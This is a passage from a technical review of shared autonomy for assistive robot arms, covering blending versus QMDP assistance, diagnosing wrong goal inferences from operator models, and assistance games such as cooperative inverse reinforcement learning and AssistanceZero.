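Several recent studies compare blending with direct control. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, 12 people grasped objects using direct control, standard blending, and blending with resistance that conveys the robot's confidence. Each person did 36 trials, in which they kept one goal, switched once on an audio cue, or switched away from a goal and back again.

Standard blending shortened completion times compared with direct control, but it did not bring the operator's and robot's commands into closer agreement. When people switched back and forth, agreement was worse than with direct control. Only one participant preferred standard blending to the other two methods. Participants in the Javdani studies were not asked to change their minds, so the results do not show whether QMDP assistance would have handled such changes better.

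The main study by Song and colleagues shows why direct control is a useful comparison. Seventeen novices rearranged objects using a joystick, spoken instructions to the vision-language-action model, or both. The combined system, Assistron, completed 91.3% of the subtasks in an average of 324.5 seconds, against 96.3% in 305.9 seconds with the joystick alone. Assistron was slightly worse on both measures, but its main benefit, which neither measure captures, was that participants reported much less mental and physical effort. They also trusted Assistron less than the joystick.

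Fu and colleagues did not compare their particle filter with standard predict-then-blend or QMDP assistance. *SAPS* (2026) compares direct control, blending, robot takeover and a rule based on the angle between commands, in a study with 14 able-bodied participants and a case study in a user's home.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a cursor-control study with 12 people. The conditions included manual control, two learned assistants, and one in which participants set the level of assistance themselves. Letting participants set the level would also be useful in a comparison of QMDP and blending, because it would show how much help people want from each system.

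### Small samples and missing users

The main analyses of the three Javdani studies covered 10, 22 and 26 people. With ten people, as in the grasping study, a simple paired test has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is about as large as the standard deviation of the participants' differences. The study could therefore easily have missed a moderate preference for either system.

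The scenes were also small, with three or four goals in the Javdani studies and six in the October 2026 study. With more objects, confidence-based blending should wait longer before it helps, which favours QMDP assistance. But the objects may lie in more directions, leaving fewer movements that help with all of them. Testing the same people with three, six and twelve objects would show which effect is stronger.

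Most of the evidence that QMDP assistance is better than blending comes from one research group, which designed the method, implemented the baseline and chose the tasks. Another group could repeat the comparison with the same robot and food task but have advocates of blending tune the baseline.

The feeding study, like those of Assistron and most of the other recent systems, recruited only able-bodied people. People with motor impairments may gain more from early help if each mode switch takes them longer. In the Assistron study, participants who were slower with the joystick saved more time with assistance, though this comparison has the same arithmetic problem as the one in the grasping study. People with impairments may also find it harder to correct a robot that moves without being asked. We can learn little from five minutes of practice about an arm that someone will use every day. The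 three-week study by Kim and colleagues shows that longer tests with intended users are possible.

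## Finding and repairing wrong goal inferences

A high probability means only that one goal explains the operator's inputs better than the other goals on the list. The operator model may be wrong, the list may lack the true goal, or the system may have misjudged the cup's position from the camera image. All three errors look the same to the operator, who sees the arm heading somewhere they don't want, but each needs a different repair.

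To find out why the assistance opposed the operator, the builder can replay a recorded trial with the true goal's probability set to 1, as Javdani and colleagues did with some of their grasping trials. If the recalculated assistance still opposes the operator, the cost function or the target position is probably wrong. If the opposition disappears, the belief about the goal was wrong because of how the software interpreted the operator's inputs.

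| Cause | Sign in the recordings | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cost | Operators turn aside at the same place, whatever their goal | Add what they are avoiding to the cost |
| Missing goal | No listed goal explains the whole movement well | Give back control, then add the goal |
| Wrong rationality parameter | Goals with a probability of 0.9 are wrong much more than one time in ten | Refit the parameter, or estimate it during the movement |
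| Wrong idea of how the robot moves | The operator makes the same mistake with every goal | Learn the operator's idea from trials with known goals |
| Interface slips | Isolated inputs that the operator reverses at once | Add slips to the operator model |
| Reaction to the assistance | Inputs differ between assisted and unassisted trials | Refit the model on assisted trials |
| Mislocated object | Small, steady pushes against the arm close to the target | Weaken the help near the target, or move the target |

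### A detour that looks like a different goal

Suppose the operator wants the right-hand cup, but a bottle that isn't in the software's model stands in the way. The operator pushes left twice to get around it. At *β* = 1, each push multiplies the odds on the left-hand cup by 7.4, so the probability of this wrong goal reaches 0.982. If the robot carries out every push and the operator then moves it forward two cells, that probability rises to 0.994. The operator then has to push right three times before the right-hand cup becomes more probable, at 0.609.

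An alarm for improbable inputs would not catch this error in time, because the model assigns a high probability to two left pushes from someone who wants the left cup. The builder is more likely to find the error by comparing trials. If people who want different cups all turn left at the same place, something at that place is probably missing from the cost function.

Adding the bottle to the operator's cost function removes the false evidence. If the bottle and the clutter beside it force every route to start by going left, then the shortest route to either cup starts that way. A left push is therefore equally probable under both goals, and the belief stays at 0.5.

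The robot's own cost function needs the same correction, or the assistance might steer the gripper into the bottle.

### A goal that is not on the list

Suppose the operator wants a bowl to the left of both cups, and the robot carries out every push. Two left pushes bring the gripper in front of the left cup, and a third takes it past. Someone who wanted the left cup would make that third push with probability only 0.107. Yet the inferred probability that the goal is the left cup rises from 0.982 to 0.989, because someone who wanted the right cup would be even less likely to make that push.

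Adding a "none of these" entry, which assigns equal probability to all three pushes, prevents this. In the table, each cup and the new entry start with a prior of one third.

| Pushes so far | Left cup | Right cup | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.541 | 0.073 | 0.385 |
| Left, left | 0.656 | 0.012 | 0.332 |
| Left, left, left | 0.385 | 0.004 | 0.611 |
| Left, right, left, right | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.875 |

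In the last row, the operator goes back and forth, which is unlikely for someone who wants either cup. Without the "none of these" entry, each cup would have a probability of 0.5, and a planner that averages over goals would drive the arm forward with almost full assistance. With it, the two cups together have a probability of 0.125. The entry has no position, so it adds no direction to the average, and the assistance falls to about an eighth of full strength.

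The "none of these" entry also weakens help when the goal is on the list. After one left push, the left cup has a probability of 0.541 instead of 0.881. Between the two cups' columns, a push toward the wanted cup multiplies its odds against "none of these" by 1.4, while a push the other way divides them by 5.3, so the operator needs five correct pushes to make up for one slip. An equal prior for this entry is probably too high for an operator with a tremor.

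### Measuring how well the best goal fits

Zurek and colleagues estimate a separate rationality parameter for each listed goal and treat it as a measure of fit. The excess cost *E* of a movement is the cost so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from here, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. After three left pushes on the grid, *E* is 2 steps for the left cup and 6 for the right. Unlike the goal probabilities, which depend on how these values compare, each goal's measure of fit depends on the size of its own *E*.

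With *n* updates and *k* dimensions of movement, the probability of the movement under a goal is approximately proportional to

*β*^(*nk*/2) × exp(−*β**E*).

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to *β* to zero gives *nk*/(2*β*) − *E* = 0, so the best-fitting value is

*β* = *nk* / (2*E*).

Zurek and colleagues add a constant to *E*, which keeps the estimate finite when the operator steers perfectly. They then blend the operator's input with help toward the most probable goal, setting the operator's share of the command to 1/*β*, or to 1 if *β* is below 1.

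Suppose a movement has 20 updates in three dimensions and an excess cost of 10. Ignoring the constant, *β* is (20 × 3)/(2 × 10) = 3, and the operator supplies a third of the command. If the excess cost is 60, *β* is 0.5 and the operator has full control. Doubling every cost in the first case would halve *β* to 1.5 and double the operator's share, so the builder has to scale the costs before using this rule, which depends on their units.

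Eleven people tested the method by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard. Zurek and colleagues compared it with no assistance and with blending based on the distance to the predicted goal.

When the goal was on the list, the new method required significantly less effort than no assistance and produced smaller errors, and it did about as well as blending. In two other tasks, reaching an unlisted position and pouring from a cup, the software lacked the right goal. Participants made significantly smaller errors with the new method than with blending (*p* = 0.005) and pressed fewer keys (*p* = 0.0005). They did about as well as with no assistance, which is the best to expect when software detects that it cannot help.

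Participants then demonstrated each new task five times, and the software learned a cost function from the demonstrations. For pouring, the learned assistance reduced effort and made the movement significantly smoother than direct control. For the simple reaching task, it reduced only effort. On these two tasks, participants gave low ratings to every method except the version that had learned the task.

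An arm can move smoothly even when the system has inferred the wrong goal. In the pouring task, blending produced smoother movements than the other methods, apparently because it forced the arm to the wrong goal and prevented participants from pouring at all. A builder looking for errors in recordings should therefore check where the arm ended up before judging how smoothly it moved.

Zurek and colleagues warn that an extremely noisy operator can look like someone with a new goal. The software would then withdraw its help and might learn a false goal from the demonstrations. Briefly asking the operator before adding a goal would prevent the software from learning a false one. The study was done in simulation, where steering is easier than with a joystick and a real arm, so it provides little evidence of how often the software would mistake noise for a new goal in a home.

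### When the rationality parameter is wrong

If *β* is too high, the software is overconfident about the user's goal. Fitting one value per operator helps with lasting differences between people, but it doesn't account for changes in the same person, who may steer worse when tired.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, keep a belief over the parameter as well as the goal:

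*b*′(*β*, *g*) ∝ *p*(*u* | *x*, *g*, *β*) *b*(*β*, *g*).

About ten possible values of *β* were enough. The software also gradually moves its belief over these values back toward equal probabilities, so that old evidence counts for less.

On the grid, suppose *β* is either 1 or 0, with equal priors. When *β* is 0, every push is equally probable whatever the goal. Two left pushes give the left cup a probability of 0.742 instead of 0.982. After left, right, left, right, *β* has a 0.933 probability of being 0. Inferring *β* works much like adding a "none of these" entry, but the software keeps the two cups' probabilities and can resume helping once the inputs make sense again.

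Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small drone that had to fly past a walking person. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated drone. Two comparison versions kept *β* fixed, one at 0.05 for low confidence and the other at 10 for high confidence.

| What the drone's model lacked | Result of estimating *β* |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About as safe and fast as the fixed values |
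| A coffee spill that people walked around | Kept farther from people and arrived sooner |
| One of the places people walked to | About as safe, and several seconds faster |

The spill is a real version of the bottle problem. The drone had the right goal for the person, but the detour made the person's walk look irrational. The software could detect the detour because it took the person off every route to which the model assigned a high probability. With two cups, a detour around a bottle on the way to one cup can coincide with the direct route to the other, and estimating *β* then helps much less.

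The result applies only partly to shared autonomy. When its confidence drops, a drone can stay safe by keeping farther away from the person, but an assistive arm has to help less, and its operator may depend on that help. The people in the recordings also could not react to the simulated drone, whereas an operator constantly reacts to the arm.

### When similar routes count separately

Adjusting a single number cannot fix a model whose form is wrong. For example, the maximum-entropy model treats each route as a separate option, so adding several nearly identical routes on the right lowers the predicted probability that a person goes left.

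*LESS is More* describes an online test of this prediction. People chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left one. Another group had the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The standard model predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, because

0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.525) = 0.23.

In fact, 41% did. The study's own model predicted 47.5%. It divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are:

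*p*(*ξ*) ∝ exp(−*C*(*ξ*)) / (density of routes similar to *ξ*).

The observed share differed significantly from the standard prediction but not from the corrected one. However, only 37 people saw the version with extra paths, and they chose from pictures of complete routes rather than steering an arm.

The correction also changes how much a robot infers from a movement. With the standard model, the robot infers too little from a route that resembles many others and too much from an unusual one. In simulation, inference was better when the robot used whichever model had generated the behaviour, so the correction would make inference worse if people followed the standard model.

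Twelve people then guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug, for example keeping it away from a laptop. Computing the probabilities requires a sample of alternative movements, so the researchers checked whether different samples led to the same conclusion. In the laptop task, with samples of up to 100 movements, the corrected model was more consistent when the models learned from one demonstration. When they learned from all 12 demonstrations together, the standard model was more consistent at the smallest sample size. These tests did not measure whether the conclusions were correct.

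The correction matters less with ordinary cost-to-go values, which ignore the number of routes, than with soft values.

### Operators who misjudge the robot

A user who sits facing the arm may push the joystick left to move the arm to its own right. The push is deliberate and would make sense if the joystick worked as the user imagines. After two such pushes, the software infers the wrong cup with a probability of 0.982, and treating the user's mistake as random noise only slows the wrong inference.

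*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for learning the operator's beliefs about how the system moves. The method assumes that people act almost optimally given those beliefs.

1. The operator attempts several tasks whose goals the software knows.
2. The software searches for rules of movement under which the operator's inputs would have been good choices.
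3. When the operator later has an unknown goal, the software uses these rules to work out where each input was meant to lead.
4. It then carries out whichever action really leads there.

Step 1 needs known goals because the inputs alone are ambiguous. Two left pushes could equally come from an operator who wants the left cup and understands the joystick or from one who wants the right cup and thinks left and right are reversed. If the goal is known to be the right cup, the same two pushes favour the reversed understanding by 55 to 1. A single known goal isn't enough either, because an operator who believed that every input led straight to the right cup could push anything, so any recording of attempts to reach that cup would fit the belief.

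In one simulation, the operator's four direction buttons did not do what the operator expected. The software learned the operator's confusion more easily when it was the same across the whole grid than when it varied by location. In another simulation, the operator ignored inertia and kept overshooting the target or leaving the screen. With the learned correction, the operator tended to move directly to the target.

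Twelve people then played a moon-landing game, 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. They tended to crash as if they underestimated gravity, and the software found that their inputs fit a slower version of the game better than the real one. Assistance significantly increased successful landings and reduced crashes (*p* < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

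The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which may make the game easier for anyone. A comparison with a craft that was only slower would show how much the learned model added. The method assumes that the operator's idea doesn't change, so it is better suited to an experienced user who still finds the controls awkward than to a beginner who is learning quickly.

Interface slips need a different repair because the operator knows which input is correct. A slip is usually a single input, and the operator reverses it as soon as they notice. Allowing for one random press in five does little about deliberate inputs that the model misinterprets. In the bottle example, it lowers the wrong cup's probability only from 0.982 to 0.934. Too high an assumed slip rate also delays help for everyone, so a builder should look for repeated patterns before raising it.

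### People who change their steering because of the help

Builders usually fit the operator model to data from people steering alone, then use it while the robot helps. Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa, in *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy* (2016), point out that this assumes people steer the same way in both cases. But in the earlier grasping study, some people eased off when the robot helped and others resisted it.

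They propose to adjust the unassisted model as little as possible while matching the average features of people's inputs during assistance. A feature might be whether an input opposes the robot's last movement. Minimising the divergence from the old model *p*₀ gives a new one of the form

*p*(*u* | history) ∝ *p*₀(*u*) exp(*w* · *f*(*u*, history)),

where *f* lists the features and *w* holds the weights that make the averages match.

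Suppose the data show that people tend to resist the robot, so the factor exp(*w* · *f*) is 2 for a push against the robot's last step and 1 for other pushes. The robot has just stepped left, and the operator pushes right. Under the old model, this push favours the right cup by 7.4 to 1. The new model lowers this to 5.4 to 1, because people who want the left cup also resist sometimes.

A better model changes the assistance, and people may then change their steering again. Javdani and colleagues therefore suggest working in rounds. After each round of assistance, the software refits the model to all the recordings so far. The 2016 paper describes only planned experiments, in a grid game where the robot could switch control modes for the player. Javdani developed the idea further in a chapter of the 2017 thesis.

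The rounds could also reinforce a mistake. If the robot pulls firmly toward the left cup, some people may give up and take it, and the recordings will look as if they wanted it all along. Asking participants to name their goal beforehand, as in the feeding study, would prevent this during development, but it is harder to do in daily use.

People may change their goal because of the robot. Javdani and colleagues describe a game-theoretic method by Nikolaidis and colleagues (2017) that estimates how willing each person is to change.

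### An object in the wrong place

The software can infer the right goal and still pull the arm to the wrong spot, as it did in the feeding study when it mislocated bites of food. More evidence for the goal makes this worse because it strengthens the pull.

The error matters at the end of the approach but hardly at all early on. From 60 cm away, a cup that is 2 cm from its recorded position changes the direction by only about 2 degrees. But suppose that, with the Javdani cost, full assistance moves the fork at 10 cm per second and starts to fade 10 cm from the target. At the true position, 2 cm from the recorded one, the assistance still pulls at 2 cm per second. The operator has to keep pushing against it at that speed to hold the fork still. If they let go for one second, the fork drifts 1.3 cm back toward the recorded position.

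Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting this situation and reducing the assistance. The sign is that the operator pushes steadily against the robot within a few centimetres of a target that already has a high probability. A builder could also move the recorded target to wherever the operator holds the gripper. That would keep the help for later attempts but also preserve the operator's own mistakes, so reducing the assistance seems the safer first step.

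### What letting the robot finish alone protects

Javdani and colleagues argue that calculating the cost-to-go as if the robot will finish the task alone makes their method more robust to modelling errors. But an error in the belief about the user's goal can still send the arm the wrong way.

Suppose the belief in the left cup is still 0.982 because of the detour, and the gripper is at (0, 4), between the cups. The expected costs are

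left: 1 + 0.982 × 1 + 0.018 × 3 = 2.04 steps

right: 1 + 0.982 × 3 + 0.018 × 1 = 3.96 steps.

Each cost-to-go, 1 or 3 steps, is correct. The robot still steps left. If it then had to go to the right cup, the whole trip would take 4 steps instead of 2.

Finishing alone protects the cost-to-go from errors about how well people steer, such as a wrong *β*, but not from errors about what they are trying to avoid. If the operator model and the planner share a cost function that leaves out the bottle, both the belief and the cost-to-go are wrong.

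In their 2016 paper, Javdani and colleagues say that they assume the operator will give no more input because this saves computation. They also note that a planner making this assumption cannot predict when a movement will make the operator fight the robot. They propose predicting the operator's response for a few steps and assuming that the robot finishes alone after that. This would let the robot avoid some conflicts, but an error in the operator model would then affect the cost-to-go as well as the belief.

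### How much a small model error matters

No operator model will be exact, so a builder needs to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for software that infers what people want from recordings of their behaviour. They represent what a person wants as a list of numbers, *θ*, and measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the true probability of what the person does divided by the probability the model assumes.

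The first result is discouraging. When actions are continuous, it is possible to construct, for any set of recordings, a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but for whom the software infers a badly wrong *θ*, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings, which would be a remarkable coincidence in practice.

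The second result gives a bound for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in *θ* ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence.

The average is over the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* measures how sharply the probability of an action peaks as *θ* varies. The bound requires, roughly, that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

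Tests of this relationship used simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and recordings from ten people playing a moon-landing game. In the game, the software had to infer the landing pad's position, which is close to inferring a goal. The inferred position became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to a policy trained to imitate the ten players. That policy stood in for the real players, so the best model in this test was a perfect match, and no builder will have a model that accurate.

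A large error in the model of the person can still do serious harm. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a person's irrationality with inference that always assumes the standard exponential model. Assuming the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a person goes to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a better one. Under the standard model, that choice implies that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the better one.

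An average can also hide the errors that matter most when controlling an arm. If the model is inaccurate only beside the bottle, where the detour happens, the average divergence may still be small.

Goal inference is harder than these results suggest because the answer has to come early enough to help. Given enough inputs, Bayes' rule converges on the listed goal whose model is closest to the operator's real behaviour, so a moderately wrong model often identifies the correct goal eventually. The operator who goes around the bottle pushes left twice, forward twice and right four times. The last of these pushes brings the right cup's probability to 0.920, but by then the operator has steered eight of the ten steps.

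## Assistance games and what a robot arm can test of them

The theory of assistance games describes how a machine can help a person without knowing that person's aims. It covers how the machine should act, when it should ask, and how the person will behave in response. A robot arm that plans over several possible goals is one case, and experiments with an arm, two cups and a joystick can test part of the theory.

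### Decision-theoretic assistance

In 2007, Fern and colleagues proposed treating many kinds of assistance, from organising office tasks to helping people with dementia, as a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's goal. In their hidden-goal model, the assistant shares the person's rewards and can choose to do nothing, so it steps in only when it expects this to increase the total reward.

An assistant has no record of a new user's habits. Fern and colleagues therefore start from the exponential operator model and count it as a number of imaginary observations, *n*₀. After *n* real observations in a given state, with a known goal, the estimated probability of action *a* is

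(*n*₀ × model's probability of *a* + times the user chose *a*) / (*n*₀ + *n*).

At the start of the grid, with *β* = 1, the model predicts that a user who wants the left cup will push forward with probability 0.468 and left with the same probability. If *n*₀ is 10 and the user has pushed forward all ten times, the estimates become 0.734 for forward and 0.234 for left. They now reflect this user's habit of going forward first, although both pushes are equally good.

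Twelve computer science students tested the assistant in the door and kitchen games. In the kitchen, the assistant could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, but it could not pour, because pouring is irreversible. The table compares two ways of estimating the future cost after the assistant's next action.

| Game | Assistant knows the goal from then on | Person finishes alone |
|---|---|---|
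| Doors | 51% of actions saved | 55% of actions saved |
| Kitchen | 54% of actions saved | 64% of actions saved |

Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that was told the goal would have saved 78%. In the kitchen, the first version tended to wait until one dish was much more likely than the others. This is probably because an assistant that plans as if it will know the dish by its next turn calculates that it loses little by waiting, while one that plans as if this turn is its last chance to help acts at once. QMDP assumes the goal will be known by the next turn, so it can wait too long when the assistant is allowed to do nothing.

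Fern and colleagues also applied the method to a desktop program that suggests three folders whenever someone opens or saves a file. They replayed 810 recorded requests over 226 folders with a simulated user. The existing program made one prediction per request and considered only folders the user had visited and their parent folders. With it, the simulated user needed 1.37 clicks on average. Considering every folder reduced the average to 1.32, predicting again after each click reduced it to 1.34, and doing both reduced it to 1.23. Lengthening the list of goals therefore helped about as much as updating the belief.

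As in the arm's operator model, the person in this model acts as if the assistant did not exist.

### Two players with one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a player instead. Their *assistance game*, which they called a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, consists of

- a set of states *s*, which both players see
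- a set of actions for the person, *a*ᴴ, and another for the robot, *a*ᴿ
- a rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) for how the two actions change the state
- a hidden parameter *θ*, which describes what the person wants and which only the person knows
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which both players receive
- a starting distribution over *s* and *θ*, which both players know
- a discount factor that says how much later rewards count.

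At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. Because they receive the same reward, the robot gains from learning *θ* and the person gains from teaching it, so the designer does not have to reward learning or teaching separately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the value of teaching with an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple 1 − *θ*. The person makes two items, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes people work this way would infer only that *θ* is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person instead makes one of each, worth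 1, the same robot infers that *θ* is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's, even though the robot assumes the person is not teaching.

### From the game to the arm's planning problem

The assistance game becomes the POMDP of shared autonomy if the designer fixes the person's policy in advance.

1. Choose a policy *π*(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *θ*) for the person. It gives the probability of each action and never changes.
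2. Treat *θ* as the hidden part of the state, since the robot cannot see it.
3. Treat the person's action as a random event. The probability of reaching *s*′ after the robot's action is then Σ *π*(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *θ*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), where the sum runs over the person's actions.
4. Average the reward over the person's actions in the same way.
5. Treat the action that the robot sees as an observation. The new belief *b*′(*θ*) is proportional to *π*(*a*ᴴ | *s*, *θ*) *b*(*θ*).

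Only one decision-maker is left, and it faces a hidden state, known probabilities and informative observations. If we write *g* for *θ*, *x* for *s*, *u* for *a*ᴴ and −*C* for *R*, this becomes the arm's planning problem, with *π* as the operator model *p*(*u* | *x*, *g*). The only difference is the order of moves, since the arm sees the operator's push before it acts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that another reduction still lets the person teach the robot. In it, a coordinator who does not know *θ* instructs both players. The person's instruction is a rule that gives an action for every possible *θ*, such as "push left for the left cup and right for the right cup" on the grid. The hidden state is no larger than before, and the best pair of policies depends only on the visible state and the robot's belief. But the coordinator has many more options. With three pushes and two cups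 there are 3² = 9 rules for the person, and with ten cups there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The arm's planner compares only three steps in either case.

### What a fixed operator model leaves out

Someone who wants the left cup might push left early just to teach the robot which cup they want. The standard model gives that push the same probability as a forward push.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that ignoring teaching can make a robot impossible to correct. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block, and the robot places the fourth.

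A perfectly rational person who ignores the robot always starts at the side for shape A, but only half the time for shape B. If *b* is the robot's initial probability for A, a block at the side raises it to

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

When *b* is 0.2, the result is 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes shape B. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes B. Whenever *b* is below one third, a person who wants A cannot prevent this, and assuming that the person is more rational does not help.

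Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person has thought about how a standard robot would respond. Such a person starts at the side for A and on top for B, because each choice makes the desired response more likely. The robot can then infer the shape from one block, whatever it believed before. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. It gives the best possible result when each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

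They tested this only by calculation, and the benefit depends on people actually teaching. If *b* is 0.2 and the person ignores the robot, the standard robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects teaching gets every A right but mistakes half the Bs for As, so it is right only 60% of the time. If the person does teach, it is always right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot's responsiveness gives people more control even if the model of teaching is inaccurate. That seems correct for people who learn the signals, but newcomers would see more mistakes at first.

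A joystick makes the problem less severe because the operator gives many inputs. When the gripper is directly in front of the left cup, at (−2, 0), no single push can more than double the odds on that cup, however rational the operator, but four forward pushes can multiply them by almost 16. The robot would also step forward from there regardless of which cup it thought more likely. A limit on what one input can reveal matters most just before an action the operator cannot undo.

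**A person who adapts.** In their grasping study, Javdani and colleagues saw some people ease off when the robot helped and others resist. A planner that models the user with a fixed policy cannot predict either reaction. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the case where both players learn. Finding the best pair of policies is intractable in general, even when the players share a reward. For communication games, a special class of assistance games, the paper proposes learning rules that keep one player's behaviour more stable than the other's. An arm's designer could try something similar by holding the assistance constant for a whole session, so that the operator can get used to it before the software refits its model.

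An operator who expects help may let go of the joystick when the arm heads for the right cup, so letting go is evidence that the robot has the right goal. Suppose people let go 80% of the time when the arm is heading for their cup and 20% of the time when it is not. If the robot gives the cup it is heading for a probability of 0.5, seeing the operator let go raises that to 0.8. The robot can make this inference only if its model of the operator includes the robot's own actions.

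### Acting, asking and waiting

A designer could separate learning what people want from acting on it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an early and naive plan of this kind for AI in general, which was to infer a reward function from a large record of human behaviour and then train a system to maximise it. Assistance games were a response to some of the plan's problems.

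Rohin Shah, first author of a 2020 paper comparing reward learning with assistance, explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL. In reward learning, one module estimates what the person wants and passes the estimate, which may be a whole probability distribution, to a second module that acts on it. In assistance, a single planner does both, so its plans can depend on what it expects to learn later.

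In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling, and finish the pie. A reward-learning robot cannot make this plan, because it finishes learning before it acts.

Robot arms have acted usefully while unsure of the user's goal. Turning the fork downward in the feeding study was like making the crust before knowing which filling the user wants. QMDP is enough for this because it assumes that the robot will learn the goal before it has to choose between goals.

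Shah imagines a household robot that asks what time its owner likes to eat, what colour to paint the house, and where the owner would hide if aliens landed. All three questions are about the owner's preferences, but only the first is likely to affect what the robot does, so a planner that combines learning with acting would skip the other two. The arm studies provide little evidence on this, because neither Gopinath and Argall's mode selection nor the later turn-taking system calculated whether an answer would change the robot's next action.

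**Waiting for more input.** QMDP sometimes waits, but only because it assumes it will learn the user's goal without having to do anything to find out. Waiting for Alice makes sense because the robot knows when she will be home and that it can ask her then. An arm would need a similar model of when its operator is likely to give more input. The kitchen results show that a robot can also miss chances to help by waiting. No arm study has yet distinguished waiting because input is on its way from waiting because confidence is low.

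### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

Most tests of assistance games have used about ten goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a test with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft while an assistant, which cannot see the plan, also places and breaks blocks. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and each cell is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Each correct action by either player adds 1 to the score, and each incorrect action subtracts 1.

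The rewards add up block by block, so the assistant needs only a probability for each kind of block in each cell, not a list of all these houses, which no software could produce. If a block is correct with probability *p*, placing it has an expected immediate reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 0.5. The next block of a half-built wall can be almost certain even when every complete design is extremely improbable. For the same reason, an arm can move forward while it is still uncertain which cup the operator wants.

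An assistant trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, built only 7% of the house, even with a modified reward and extra training signals. Laidlaw and colleagues think the rewards were too noisy for it to learn to predict the house and, at the same time, learn to act on the prediction. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

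AssistanceZero separates the two tasks during training but combines them in its planning. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible moves. One neural network suggests the assistant's actions, estimates future reward, and predicts both the house and the person's next action. The search uses these predictions to simulate how the game might continue, and the network then learns from the search and from what actually happened. With the same simulated person, the trained assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well without searching at run time. This could help an arm that has 20 milliseconds for each decision, although its designers would first have to train it on suitable scenes.

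The quality of the assistant depended heavily on how the person was simulated in training. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions, and an expert helper took part in half of the sessions. Models that imitated the recordings predicted people's actions far better than models trained only to maximise reward. The reward-maximising models finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42%, and training with these models produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from a model that combined imitation with planning. The recordings also suggest that people change their behaviour when they have help, because models predicted building slightly better when they were trained on the same kind of session, assisted or solo.

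Laidlaw and colleagues then compared assistants using the combined model as the simulated person.

| Assistant | Person's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions and acts when confident | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people took part in the final study. Each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four, in varying orders, were alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks,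 it often removed the others itself.

AssistanceZero still plans against a fixed model of the person, so it solves the POMDP rather than the full game. It can interpret actions as teaching only to the extent that the people in the recorded data taught. The study also had no assistant that inferred the house design and helped build only the most likely one, so it does not repeat the comparison between QMDP and blending at a larger scale.

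### Help without a goal

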